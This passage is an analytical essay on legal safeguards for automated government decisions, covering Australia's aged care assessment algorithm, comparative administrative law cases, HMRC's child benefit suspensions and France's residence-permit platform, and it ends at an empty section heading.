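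Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, said that only about half of one per cent of assessments went to review, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). That figure cannot establish that the assessment tool is accurate. If 50 out of 1,000 people received the wrong level and 5 asked for a review, the request rate would be half of one per cent and at least 45 errors would remain. People have reasons not to ask for one. A review can take up to 90 days, and some families feared that it would lower their funding, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) makes a similar point, that complaints in general place the heaviest burden on those least able to pursue them.

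Of 606 review requests that the department had finalised, it confirmed the original decision in 92 and changed it in 132. People withdrew another 215, and 102 had no legal standing. Applicants succeeded in 59% of the 224 requests with a reported decision either way. People with strong cases are more likely to request a review, so the error rate across all assessments must be much lower, but in a well-run system most reviews that reach a decision would usually confirm the original one.

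The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission asked for scrutiny of the ban on overrides and warned that a tool can treat groups unequally without using age or any other protected characteristic. Critics objected that the ombudsman would examine complaints about the tool but not the algorithm itself.

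His report of 26 October went further than the critics had feared. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found the system's administration unreasonable and recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry, one on explaining automated decisions and publishing the rules behind them, and the other on having a body to audit them. But the critics were partly right, because he did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong.

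The ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box", whereas a departmental official had written in October 2025 that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both were partly right. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based, so someone who has the rules can follow the calculation. But the published regulations omitted the equations for the third layer, the complications. The department released information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the ombudsman was not yet sure that experts could use it to reproduce a result.

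The department defended the tool's testing by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. The ombudsman replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds that the tool combines 11 clinical instruments, each with its own error rate, and that no study has examined how well the combined result predicts the help people later need. A large number of assessments cannot show this unless someone compares the results with what happened to the people assessed.

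### The Senate's bill and the government's limited remedy

Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill to let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result. It would also require decision letters to explain how the tool was used, and would give anyone classified since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the result was wrong. The Senate passed the bill in mid-2026, with only the governing Labor Party opposed (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*).

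Rae said the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated. Waiting times were already a problem, with about 113,150 people in the queue for an assessment in October 2025. Yet Rae also said the government's own remedy would probably concern a small number of people whose needs the tool did not capture well. Correcting those few cases could not cost billions. His estimate makes sense only if he expected assessors to override the tool far more often than he thought justified. Requiring written reasons and later checking a sample of overrides would have addressed that risk.

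The government has made a series of narrower changes. On 3 June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed help. Since 29 June a delegate has been able to return an assessment to the assessor for amendment. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports critics' description of this function in its headline. The function helps if an answer was wrong, but if every answer was right and the result still looks absurd, the assessor is tempted to change an answer until the algorithm produces a suitable level. That would corrupt the data the department needs to improve the tool.

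Rae also promised that delegates would be able to refer exceptional cases to the head of the department, who could exercise discretion. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which represents aged care users, called the idea sensible but wanted independent advocates involved and clearer rights of appeal. The government expects referrals to start in January 2027. Someone would finally have the power to depart from the result, but the person who met the applicant still would not. How many people benefit will depend on how willing delegates are to refer cases and how quickly the department deals with them.

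The department only "noted" the ombudsman's recommendation for a wider override. According to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, a Senate committee's interim report in late November again called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool. Yesil rightly observes that an override would leave the underlying scoring faults in place. The government has commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, due to report in the first half of 2027. Until January, delegates can respond to a wrong result only by asking for the answers to be checked.

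### Making agencies prove that review works

Green proposed that agencies should have to prove the value of human oversight before relying on it. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would first explain in writing why the tool suits the task, with evidence that the planned human review works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. It could use the tool only after it had published this justification, the public had had a chance to examine it, and a democratic process had approved it.

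Applying this to the aged care tool would have shown that the government introduced a different system from the one the consultants reviewed. The consultants had looked at data for a system in which a person might still make the decision, so the government would have needed new evidence to remove that person.

A rough calculation suggests that a useful test of reviewers need not be very expensive. Suppose an agency wants to know what share of wrong outputs its reviewers catch, and prepares a set of old cases with 60 known errors. If the true share is about 80%, the estimate would usually be within ten percentage points of it. To keep errors as rare as in real work, say 5%, the set needs 1,200 cases. At 20 minutes each, the test takes 400 hours, or about a week for ten officials. Establishing the right answers beforehand would take more time, especially where experts disagree, and a small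 council might have to share the work with others.

Delay is a harder objection, because people may suffer while a useful tool awaits approval. For example, a year's debate about software that could speed up asylum decisions could leave applicants waiting longer. Unaided officials also make mistakes, and Green accepts that algorithms sometimes predict more accurately than they do. Requiring evidence only for the new process could therefore preserve a worse one. The answer is to measure both on the same cases, and to let an agency pilot the tool in the meantime without allowing it to affect anyone's entitlement. The full procedure would be excessive for low-stakes uses, such as sorting incoming post, and Green does not propose it for them.

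A legislature could also approve a weak study without reading it closely, and even a good study goes out of date. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors in a pilot may catch far fewer after two years of mostly correct outputs, or after a manager doubles their caseload. If an agency changes the procedure, as HMRC did after its travel-data pilot, an approval of the kind Green proposes would need to lapse until the agency repeats the test.

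## Notice, hearing and reasons before a decision takes effect

Even a careful reviewer can consider only what is in the file. For example, if a man whose disability payment is about to stop lost his job in March, the reviewer will not see his dismissal letter unless the authority tells him what it plans to do and waits for his reply.

Administrative law lets people contest a decision through rights to notice, a hearing and reasons. The authority must tell them what it intends, what information it holds and, in some countries, that it used an automated system. They can then respond, usually in writing, and the authority must explain its decision. These rights protect people much better if the authority delays any harmful effect in the meantime, because someone who cannot pay the rent in April gains little from a successful challenge in June.

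### The same invented cases in eleven legal systems

Ferrari Zumbini led a project that gave experts a set of invented cases and asked how their own courts and officials would resolve each one. Asking lawyers whether their legal system endorses transparency reveals little, because almost every system does. The method comes from a study of European private law that began in 1993. Experts have to consider everything that would affect the outcome, including statutes, rulings and administrative habit, so experts from two countries with similar laws but different practice should give different answers.

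The project covered Austria, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the EU's own institutions, China and the United States. The experts discussed a draft questionnaire in Rome in April 2024 and adjusted it until all seven cases were at least theoretically possible in every jurisdiction. They finished their reports at the end of 2024, and the Italian and American experts updated theirs in October 2025.

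The answers are predictions by one or two academics for each jurisdiction, and courts could disagree. Some experts also had to adapt the facts. The Estonian expert thought the first case was unlikely in Estonia, where online services must let people resume an interrupted application.

### A refusal with no reasons

In that case, a restaurant owner, Mrs Ratatouille, applies online for a €5,000 bonus for businesses that lost money during the pandemic. After she has filled in every field, the platform blocks her application and shows that she is ineligible, but not which condition she fails. She cannot correct the form or submit it again, and the office tells her that the block counts as a formal refusal.

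Conticelli writes in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* that the idea came from the Dutch expert's account of real events. In a similar case in Amsterdam, a man could not complete an online form for pandemic support because, according to a message on the screen, his housing costs were too low. The authority argued that the message was not a decision, which would have left him with nothing to appeal against. In 2022 the district court ruled that it was a decision because it denied him the money.

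Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 1*, and the experts for the other nine jurisdictions agree that using an algorithm does not exempt such a refusal from court review. Nearly all of them also object to the lack of reasons, and most think it makes no difference whether the software applied fixed rules or had learned from past cases.

They differ on what the authority must tell her. In France, the authority must state in its decision that it was based on an algorithm, and she could have the refusal annulled merely because this notice was missing. She could also ask which data the system used, where they came from and how much weight each had. British law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but courts require them where fairness demands it, and the British expert expects that courts would require them here.

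German law exempts authorities from giving reasons for decisions they issue in large numbers or with automated help, if the circumstances do not call for reasons. Lawyers read this exception narrowly, as covering cases in which the reasons are obvious, and the reasons in Mrs Ratatouille's case are not obvious. However, the authority may supply its reasons later, even in court. If she turns out to be ineligible for the bonus, the court will uphold the refusal even though the authority (at first) gave no reasons. Reasons still help her to find out whether she has a case.

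The right to a hearing is weaker. German courts do not require one before an authority refuses an application, reasoning that the applicant has nothing to lose yet. Most German academics disagree, and this reasoning is hard to defend when the applicant needs the money to live on. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before an EU institution takes a measure that harms them, and the project's EU expert thinks the automatic refusal would breach the Charter.

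In the United States, Mrs Ratatouille might never get to argue about notice or reasons. The American experts describe a man who blamed a computer error for the denial of his pandemic stimulus payment. A federal court dismissed his case because it did not consider the denial enough of an injury to let him sue.

### A licence refused on a program's "negative opinion"

In the next case, an official is barely involved. Ms Tramp applies to a local authority for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. A program processes information about the area's population, traffic and economy and about her own circumstances, and produces a "negative opinion". The authority refuses the licence as contrary to the public interest, gives no further explanation, and will not let her examine the program.

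Most of the experts in Zußner and Wang (2026) consider the refusal in *Case 2* unlawful, because citing a program's opinion does not explain the decision. The Austrian expert says Ms Tramp must be able to understand which factors counted against her. The Chinese expert cites a 2021 ruling in Zhejiang province against a housing bureau that had refused a gas licence. The bureau had stressed the dangers of gas but produced no evidence that the applicant failed any legal condition. Such rights may be hard to enforce when an authority relies on software, since Ferrari Zumbini knows of no case in which a Chinese citizen has obtained information in court about an algorithm that a public authority used.

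Suppose an official explains at the trial that there is already a kiosk fifty metres away. This may be a good reason, but the program may have marked Ms Tramp down for her credit history. According to the Chinese and American experts, the authority could not rely on a human explanation given afterwards, and the EU expert doubts that the Court of Justice would allow it. British courts generally allow later evidence that clarifies a decision but not evidence that changes its basis. A Dutch court can give the authority time to repair its reasons, then annul the decision but leave the refusal in force.

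The Dutch approach avoids sending Ms Tramp back for a predictable second refusal. But it carries a particular risk with automated decisions, because an official can usually think of a plausible justification for an output, and accepting it would hide what the program did. The German experts offer a sensible compromise in which an authority may give its reasons late, but only those that actually led to the decision.

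An unexplained accusation is more serious than an unexplained refusal. De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* compares how different countries would treat a case in which a data-mining program demands extra tax and a fraud penalty from someone whose income and tax were the same as the year before. In Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, the demand would be invalid because it lacked reasons, while in Germany and Estonia the problem would be lack of proof. Requiring proof is the stronger safeguard. Robodebt had moved the burden of proof to recipients, and a clear letter explaining how the department averaged their income would not have changed that.

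### Access to the source code

Ms Tramp also asked to see the program. Italian courts have gone furthest in supporting such requests. In its 2019 ruling on the allocation of teachers to schools, Italy's Council of State said that authorities should use automation for large numbers of routine applications, but it treated the algorithm as a legal rule written in mathematical form. The rule therefore had to be public, reasonable and proportionate, like any other, and judges had to be able to examine how the authority had built it, what data had gone into it and how staff had managed it.

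In another ruling that December, the court added that an authority must also explain the formula in terms of the legal rule behind it. It rejected commercial confidentiality as an objection, because a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency this requires. American courts have tended to accept that objection. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let a company keep secret how it calculated the risk score in a criminal defendant's sentencing report.

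Spain's leading case concerns BOSCO, software that electricity suppliers use to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount on the bill. Civio, a non-profit that investigates public bodies, asked the responsible ministry for information about it and received no answer within the legal deadline. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over the technical specification and test results, but not the source code, which it considered protected by copyright. Two courts also refused access to the code. The second, in April 2024, feared that publication would help attackers reach tax records or impersonate authorised users. It also said that courts could still check the legality of the decisions, since the software was only a tool.

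On 11 September 2025, the Spanish Supreme Court overturned that ruling and recognised Civio's right to the code. The lower court's last argument was particularly weak, because a judge can correct a wrong refusal only if the customer challenges it, and few people go to court over an electricity discount. If the programmers have misread an eligibility rule, someone who reads the code can find the mistake for every customer it affects.

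The security concern is stronger, but it depends on what the code contains. An authority can remove passwords and connection details for other databases before publishing the eligibility rules. Estonia already publishes the reusable parts of its government AI projects, and the Estonian expert thinks Ms Tramp could probably find her program online.

### Explanations that people can use

Source code would still be little help to Ms Tramp herself. The German experts, borrowing a phrase from the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues, call its disclosure "neither necessary nor sufficient" for giving reasons. Ferrari Zumbini warns that full access to the documents behind a model can give people more material than anyone could review. The objection that explanations are useless is therefore correct about many of the explanations authorities might offer.

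The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its result, and the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

The court ruled that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that the agency might meet it by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency believed that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to the regulator or a court, which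 would weigh the interests on each side.

The case involved private companies, but the same right applies to public authorities. Suppose a council refuses a woman a housing allowance because her income is too high. A better letter would say that the council used the £1,720 her employer reported for March, and that she would have qualified with a monthly income of £1,500 or less. She could then see that the £1,720 includes £300 of holiday pay, and ask whether a single payment should count.

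Such a letter cannot describe the whole calculation when a model combines several dozen indicators, but it can still be useful. Suppose a parent in the Dutch childcare case had learned that the system would have scored the application lower if the parent had held a Dutch passport. The parent could not have fixed the application, but would have had a strong reason to complain.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to have the authority that used the system explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions in which an official was meaningfully involved. But it applies only if the decision is based on a system from the Act's high-risk list and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

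These limits would probably exclude both invented applicants. The project's EU expert doubts that a restaurant bonus counts as an essential benefit, and kiosk licences are not on the list. De Bellis reads the Act as also excluding the tax-fraud program, because of an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. That exception appears in the clause on credit scoring, so it is debatable whether it applies more widely, but the list does not mention tax assessment either.

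The right will probably have little effect before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. Even then, it will apply only after the decision, and only if the person asks. The French duty to state in the decision itself that an algorithm was used is more modest, but it informs people who would never have thought to ask.

### Technological due process

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Danielle Keats Citron, is an early account of how automation affects these rights. "Due process" is the US constitutional requirement that the government follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. American law traditionally distinguishes making a rule, on which the public can comment, from applying it to one person, who receives notice and a hearing.

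Citron argued that programmers change rules when they translate them into code, without any public comment, and that the system then applies the changed rules without giving people enough information to object. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that agencies could give proper notice. Officials who hear appeals would learn about automation bias and explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer. Agencies would also test their software and publish its code. The audit trail matters most to the individual, because an agency without a record of why its software stopped a payment cannot tell the recipient why.

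Even if an agency keeps an audit trail, it may have to give recipients a chance to respond before it stops paying them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before the state could end welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court did not require a hearing before disability insurance payments ended. George Eldridge had been able to see the evidence and respond in writing, he could have a full hearing afterwards, and the benefit did not depend on financial need.

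Under *Mathews*, a court considers the following:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong result, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Suppose an agency's software marks 10,000 payments to stop, 4,000 of them wrongly. A clerk could check each case beforehand for $40 and catch 90% of the mistakes. Each wrongful stop costs the person $900 in late rent, borrowing and lost time. Checking all 10,000 cases would cost $400,000 and spare 3,600 people a total of $3.24 million in harm, about eight times the cost. Another 400 people would still lose their payments wrongly. At these prices, checking prevents more harm than it costs as long as more than about 5% of the payments were marked wrongly.

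The agency would also point out that it has to keep paying the 6,000 people who should not receive the money during the check. If each gets $200 a week, a one-week check adds $1.2 million, and the total cost is only half of the harm prevented. A three-week check raises the total to $4 million, and the agency would have to recover some of the money for the check to prevent more harm than it costs. A quick check of records may therefore be easier to justify than a full hearing, even if the hearing would catch more errors.

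Judges do not calculate this literally, and $900 is a poor measure of the harm of an eviction. Citron also objected that the test measures a safeguard's value only in one person's case. Paying an expert to examine the software may seem extravagant in a dispute over a few hundred dollars, but if the expert finds a faulty rule, everyone subject to that rule benefits.

EU law points towards checking automated results before acting on them. In a 2020 case on security services' automated analysis of communications data, the Court of Justice held that a human must re-examine a positive result before the authorities take any measure against the person concerned. The project's EU expert applies this principle to automated decisions more widely. The British child benefit suspensions illustrate the risk of removing most of this check.

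### The child benefit suspensions

When HMRC expanded its travel-data pilot in August 2025, it dropped an initial check of Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records. Employers use PAYE to report wages, so a recent payslip suggested that the person still lived in Britain. In an answer to UK Parliament (2025), the government said that it had left the check out of about 23,500 enquiries "to streamline the process". Another explanation was the shortage of experienced staff.

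The search period also changed by accident. The pilot covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the Home Office now searched five years of travel, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father from Staines-upon-Thames who had spent five days in Vienna with his family in 2023, a trip too old to count under the pilot's limit. HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his benefit.

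The letters told families why HMRC doubted them, but arrived at the same time as the suspension. Families had a month to reply and had to prove where they lived by providing return tickets, a letter from a school, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. For travel to most European countries, HMRC sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. It had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families, and had not tested the letter or consulted its own customer service specialists.

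Some of the journeys never took place. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC became aware of the problems around mid-October but still opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week.

By the end of that month, HMRC had confirmed that about 15% of the 23,794 families still qualified, according to BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. By April 2026 the share was 59%, or about 14,000 families. The early figure was low because HMRC had not yet dealt with most cases. The later figure may be somewhat too high because HMRC had begun to accept confirmation by telephone without documents.

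HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment manually and could take other circumstances into account. But without the pay records or the family's answer, staff had little evidence to weigh against the match. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week at 2026–27 rates, so a suspension from the end of September to the end of December would leave it about £584 short until HMRC paid the arrears.

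When HMRC brought back a simpler version of the PAYE check, it automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. The original check would therefore probably have spared more than 5,000 families from having their payments stopped. Most of the other 8,700 or so who turned out to be eligible would still have needed a chance to respond before their payments stopped, since PAYE does not cover self-employed people or parents without a job.

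HMRC introduced that chance for the second rollout, which began in March 2026. Families now have a month to prove their eligibility before HMRC suspends payments. HMRC checks PAYE first, uses ferry and rail records as well as flights, and excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. It has also simplified the forms and lets people send evidence online.

HMRC had defended immediate suspension by pointing out that 61% of the pilot's enquiries found an ineligible claim, but the other 39% of families might have lost money they were entitled to. Suspending payments immediately also saved little. Assuming two children in each of the roughly 9,000 ineligible families in the first rollout, another four weeks of payments would have cost about £1.6 million even if HMRC recovered none of it, compared with estimated savings of £60 million from the whole rollout.

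HMRC stressed that complaints and compensation had remained low. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, about £63 each. However, families had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything, so the sum is a poor measure of the harm the suspensions did.

### Fraud and delay

Authorities often argue that openness helps people cheat. If taxpayers learn that a program examines every expense claim above £2,000, some will claim £1,990. French law gives people access to the source code behind administrative decisions, but it allows for this risk by making an exception for the prevention and investigation of offences. De Bellis thinks the exception would cover software that looks for tax fraud.

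The argument justifies secrecy about how an authority selects cases for investigation, provided that a court or auditor can see the method. It does not justify secrecy about the conditions for receiving a benefit, which are law and which people need to know to comply. Nor does it usually justify withholding the facts held against someone. If the father in Staines had learned before his benefit stopped that the airline data lacked his return flight, he could have corrected the record but gained no improper advantage. An authority may have to act without warning where someone would destroy evidence or move money, but it should need a specific reason to expect that.

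Delay is a more serious objection, because officials who are hearing one person cannot process another's claim. The Supreme Court made this point in *Mathews*, warning that the cost of extra procedure might ultimately come out of the money available for deserving claimants. Authorities can partly address this by reserving the procedure for decisions that harm someone. German law, for example, does not require reasons when an authority grants an application in full and the decision affects nobody else's rights. When an authority wants to stop a payment, it can keep paying while it waits for a reply, so that the delay does not harm a person who may be in the right.

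New applicants have no existing payment that could continue until a hearing is decided, so a long hearing can leave them without any payment while they wait. A form that, unlike Mrs Ratatouille's, identifies the missing document and lets them add it is often better for them than a formal hearing later.

Even simple safeguards take staff time. HMRC at first limited its second rollout to 50 new enquiries a week, with a quality check on every case and follow-up calls to families. It raised the limit to about 100 in the second half of April 2026. At that rate, it would need more than four and a half years to open as many enquiries as it did between August and October 2025. HMRC plans to expand again, and will then have to maintain the checks with less time for each family.

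## Time limits and remedies when an authority does not act

When an authority does not decide an application, the applicant has no decision to appeal, so the law needs another remedy. It may treat the authority's silence as a decision, let a court order the authority to decide, make the authority pay for the delay, or transfer the case to another decision-maker.

All of these remedies depend on a date from which the delay counts, so someone must have filed an application and a deadline must have passed. In automated procedures, it is often unclear whether either has happened.

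### Silence as a refusal or an approval

In France, a complete application for a residence permit is deemed refused if the prefecture, the state's local office, has not answered it within four months. Shorter periods apply to students and some workers. The applicant can then go to an administrative court, and may also ask for the reasons, which the prefecture must supply within a month.

This stops an authority from avoiding the courts by saying nothing, but applicants cannot tell whether their application is delayed or rejected. Prefectures very often go on examining a case after the four months and may still grant the permit, according to *Dégradation des délais d'instruction des titres de séjour* (2026), a report by the Défenseur des droits, France's independent rights defender. Applicants may therefore sue over a refusal that no official intended, or wait for an answer that never comes.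 Most do not learn that the refusal has taken effect, because prefectures do not have to send the formal acknowledgement that would explain it. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, confirmed in 2025 that temporary papers do not postpone the refusal, so an applicant can hold a certificate that allows her to stay while her application counts in law as refused.

In Italy, if an authority has not responded to an application by the deadline, the application is generally treated as approved without conditions, except where sensitive interests such as health, the environment or immigration are involved. France adopted a similar principle in 2013, normally with a two-month deadline, but excluded a great many procedures, including residence permits and most requests for money.

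Under deemed approval, an application is granted if the authority does not decide in time, so a shopkeeper waiting for a licence can open for business. The authority bears the consequences of its own delay, but nobody has examined the application, and the shopkeeper's neighbours may have had good grounds to object. Žuber and Biasutti (2026), in *Administrative Inactivity and Inefficiency*, compare Italy, which uses deemed approval, with Slovenia, where silence normally counts as a refusal. They argue that the Italian rule puts the public interest at high risk because no official has weighed it or given reasons.

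### Court orders to decide

In Germany, an applicant can sue an authority that, without sufficient reason, has not decided within a reasonable time. The applicant must normally wait three months before suing. If the authority has a sufficient reason, such as a sudden and temporary rush of applications, the court suspends the case and sets a new deadline. Permanent understaffing is generally not a sufficient reason. If the facts are clear and the law leaves no discretion, the court can order the authority to grant the application; otherwise it orders the authority to decide.

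The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets American federal courts "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but it sets no general deadline. Since a 1984 appeal court ruling, judges have assessed delay by considering any timetable that Congress has set, the danger to health and welfare, and the agency's other priorities. The Supreme Court added in 2004 that courts can compel only a specific action that the law requires. A court can therefore order an agency to decide one visa application, but it will usually not order the agency to run its computer system better.

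A court order leads to a decision with reasons, which a deemed refusal does not. However, each applicant has to bring a case, and an agency with a fixed number of staff may comply by moving that applicant to the front of the queue. American judges have declined to issue some orders for this reason. The German approach is better for applicants because it gives them a date from which they can sue and does not accept chronic underfunding as a defence. However, it also settles only one case at a time.

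### Payment for delay

In the Netherlands, a late authority may have to pay the applicant a penalty for each day of delay. The applicant first sends a notice of default, and the penalty begins if the authority still has not decided two weeks later. It runs for at most 42 days. At the long-standing rates, the authority pays:

- €23 a day for the first 14 days, or €322;
- €35 a day for the next 14 days, or €490;
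- €45 a day for the last 14 days, or €630.

The maximum penalty is €1,442. The applicant does not have to prove any loss, and can also ask a court to order the authority to decide and to attach a further daily penalty.

The scheme is attractive because it gives managers a financial reason to hire staff. If an agency pays the maximum in 1,000 cases, it loses €1.44 million, enough to employ about 20 officials for a year at an assumed cost of €72,000 each. But the scheme only works if the people who control the staff budget also bear the penalties. The cap is another weakness, because the agency pays no more for a decision two years late than for one six weeks late.

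Some people also requested government documents hoping that the authority would be late and have to pay them the penalty, and the Dutch Parliament removed the penalty for such requests in 2016. In 2020 it suspended the penalty in asylum cases after a backlog had made it expensive. A government can thus suspend the remedy when many people need it, although paying thousands of penalties also takes money and staff time away from clearing the backlog, as happened with late decisions on compensation for Dutch childcare parents.

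Italian law makes an authority liable for harm caused by its inaction and separately provides a fixed indemnity for the delay itself. For procedures concerning businesses, a 2013 decree set the indemnity at €30 a day, up to a ceiling of €2,000, which an applicant reaches after 67 days. Full damages have no ceiling, but the applicant must prove the harm and its cause, often years later. €2,000 is very little for someone who has lost a job because a work permit came late, and a damages claim may cost more than they can afford to risk.

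### Another official or authority decides

Italian applicants can also ask the head of the authority, or an official appointed for the purpose, to take over a late case. That person then has half the original time limit to finish it. A court that finds an authority's inaction unlawful can appoint a commissioner, the *commissario ad acta*, to decide in the authority's place.

Slovenia has no such commissioners and relies on the next higher authority. When someone appeals because an authority has not issued a decision, the higher authority asks the lower one to explain the delay and takes over the case if there is no good reason for it. It can also step in without an appeal, and must do so where delay could harm life, health, the environment or property.

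Substitution gives the applicant an answer, which money does not, but the substitute has to learn the file and usually has other work to do. Žuber and Biasutti see the widespread use of commissioners in Italy as implicit evidence that the ordinary administration cannot cope. Slovenia's arrangement has not solved the problem either, since its inspectors find missed deadlines more often than any other procedural breach.

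When software causes the delay, a substitute who uses the same program may be blocked too, so the power to decide has to include the power to work outside the system.

### How software creates silence

If an online form blocks an applicant from submitting it, for example by rejecting a foreign postcode, the authority has received nothing and no deadline begins. A Dutch court gave one applicant a way round this by treating an on-screen message as a refusal, but many broken forms do not display any message about eligibility. The applicant then needs proof of having tried to apply, such as a receipt the system issues for a failed attempt.

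Sometimes the form works but has no option for the applicant's situation. An official at a counter would write a note on the file, but a drop-down menu may list only "employee" and "self-employed" for a man who is both. He cannot continue without picking one, and either choice risks a refusal for giving false information.

A complete application can also get lost between two systems, so that the applicant's screen shows it as received but the caseworker's database has no record of it. The legal deadline still runs, and the receipt should prove this, but a court order to decide may achieve little until a technician finds the file.

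Payments can also stop without any refusal. A program flags a claim for checking and puts it on hold, as happened to some Dutch parents, and the agency says it has not decided anything yet. If the law recognises only formal decisions, the family has no money and nothing to appeal against. Stopping a payment should itself be treated as a decision because of its effect on the family. An agency could also program each hold to expire, say after 14 days, unless an official extends it in writing. An official would then have to decide whether to continue the hold, and the family could challenge the written extension.

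### The French residence-permit platform

All but the last of these faults appeared on ANEF, the French interior ministry's online service for residence permits. The ministry introduced it partly because foreigners could not get appointments at prefectures, whose online calendars were full. In 2020 the ministry told the rights defender that the new service would solve most of these appointment problems. Students had to use it from May 2021, and by mid-2025 more than 80% of permit applications came through it.

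The Défenseur des droits' *L’Administration numérique pour les étrangers en France (ANEF)* (2024) acknowledges that the ANEF platform lets people apply from home at any hour and automatically issues proof that they have done so. But the rights defender found that the ministry had introduced it too hastily and tested it too little.

One recurring fault prevented people from renewing a permit because the system still listed their previous application as open. An official had handed over the old permit without closing the file in the database that prefectures had used since the 1990s. This omission did no harm in the old software, but the new platform allowed only one application at a time and so rejected the renewal. In some cases neither the prefecture that had issued the old permit nor the one handling the renewal could remove the block, and the problem went to the national project team,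 where it could remain for many months. The government's digital directorate had warned in 2019 that the project had not properly prepared to move data out of the old system.

Other people found the option they needed greyed out. For several months, some young adults born and educated in France could not select the procedure meant for them. Some applications appeared on the applicant's screen but not on the prefecture's. Officials also reported that whenever they asked for another document, the platform started a 30-day countdown and then closed the file, even if the applicant had told them that a technical fault prevented the upload.

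The rights defender describes how this affected Mr P, a Vietnamese student. In September 2020 he applied to renew his permit through another government website. The prefecture closed the application three weeks later because students had to use ANEF, so he applied again there. The prefecture told him it had a technical problem and would give him an appointment, but it never did. In June 2021 it asked for his academic results, and then for proof of enrolment. It then asked for proof of his new address because he was moving to another part of France for a master's degree, but he had not yet found a room. By the time he found one, the platform had closed his file. It had also blocked his account because his old permit had expired almost a year earlier. He could not apply on paper until the end of 2022. By then he had spent more than two years without legal status, although he had answered every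 request he could.

None of the ordinary remedies fits Mr P's case well. The prefecture kept replying, so he had little reason to think it had refused him, and the final closure seemed to result from his failure to send a document.

Complaints about foreigners' rights made up 10% of all complaints the rights defender received in 2019 and 41% in 2025. Some of these complaints concern understaffed prefectures and procedures outside the ANEF platform, so they do not show how much of the harm the platform caused. Permit applications rose by 36% between 2019 and 2023, while staff in the ten busiest prefectures that answered the rights defender's survey rose by only 4%.

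### Delays that the statistics leave out

The average time to renew a French residence permit rose from 58 days in 2019 to 76 in 2023 and 117 in 2025. The ministry considers 30 days a reasonable standard. These averages understate the delay because the ministry counts only successful applications. If a prefecture approves eight applications after 60 days each and leaves two unanswered for a year, its reported average is 60 days.

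The time limit also starts late. Many prefectures make people who seek to regularise their status file a "pre-application" to get an appointment, and the official time limit starts only at that appointment. Associations said in court that the wait for registration in Val-de-Marne, near Paris, was about two and a half years.

The Défenseur des droits tried to estimate how many applications receive no answer. In 2023 prefectures received 1,377,382 applications, issued permits equal to 74% of that number and sent refusals equal to 3.6%, which leaves a gap of roughly 309,000. Many of these cases were still pending and others were incomplete or misdirected, so the gap does not show how many applicants were ignored. But the share of explicit refusals had fallen by a fifth since 2019, which is consistent with prefectures letting more applications lapse without an answer.

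The delays also create work, because some prefectures backdate a late permit to the day after the old one expired, to cover the gap in the person's status. One person's four-year permit had only ten months left when it arrived, so they would soon have to apply again.

### The French court rulings

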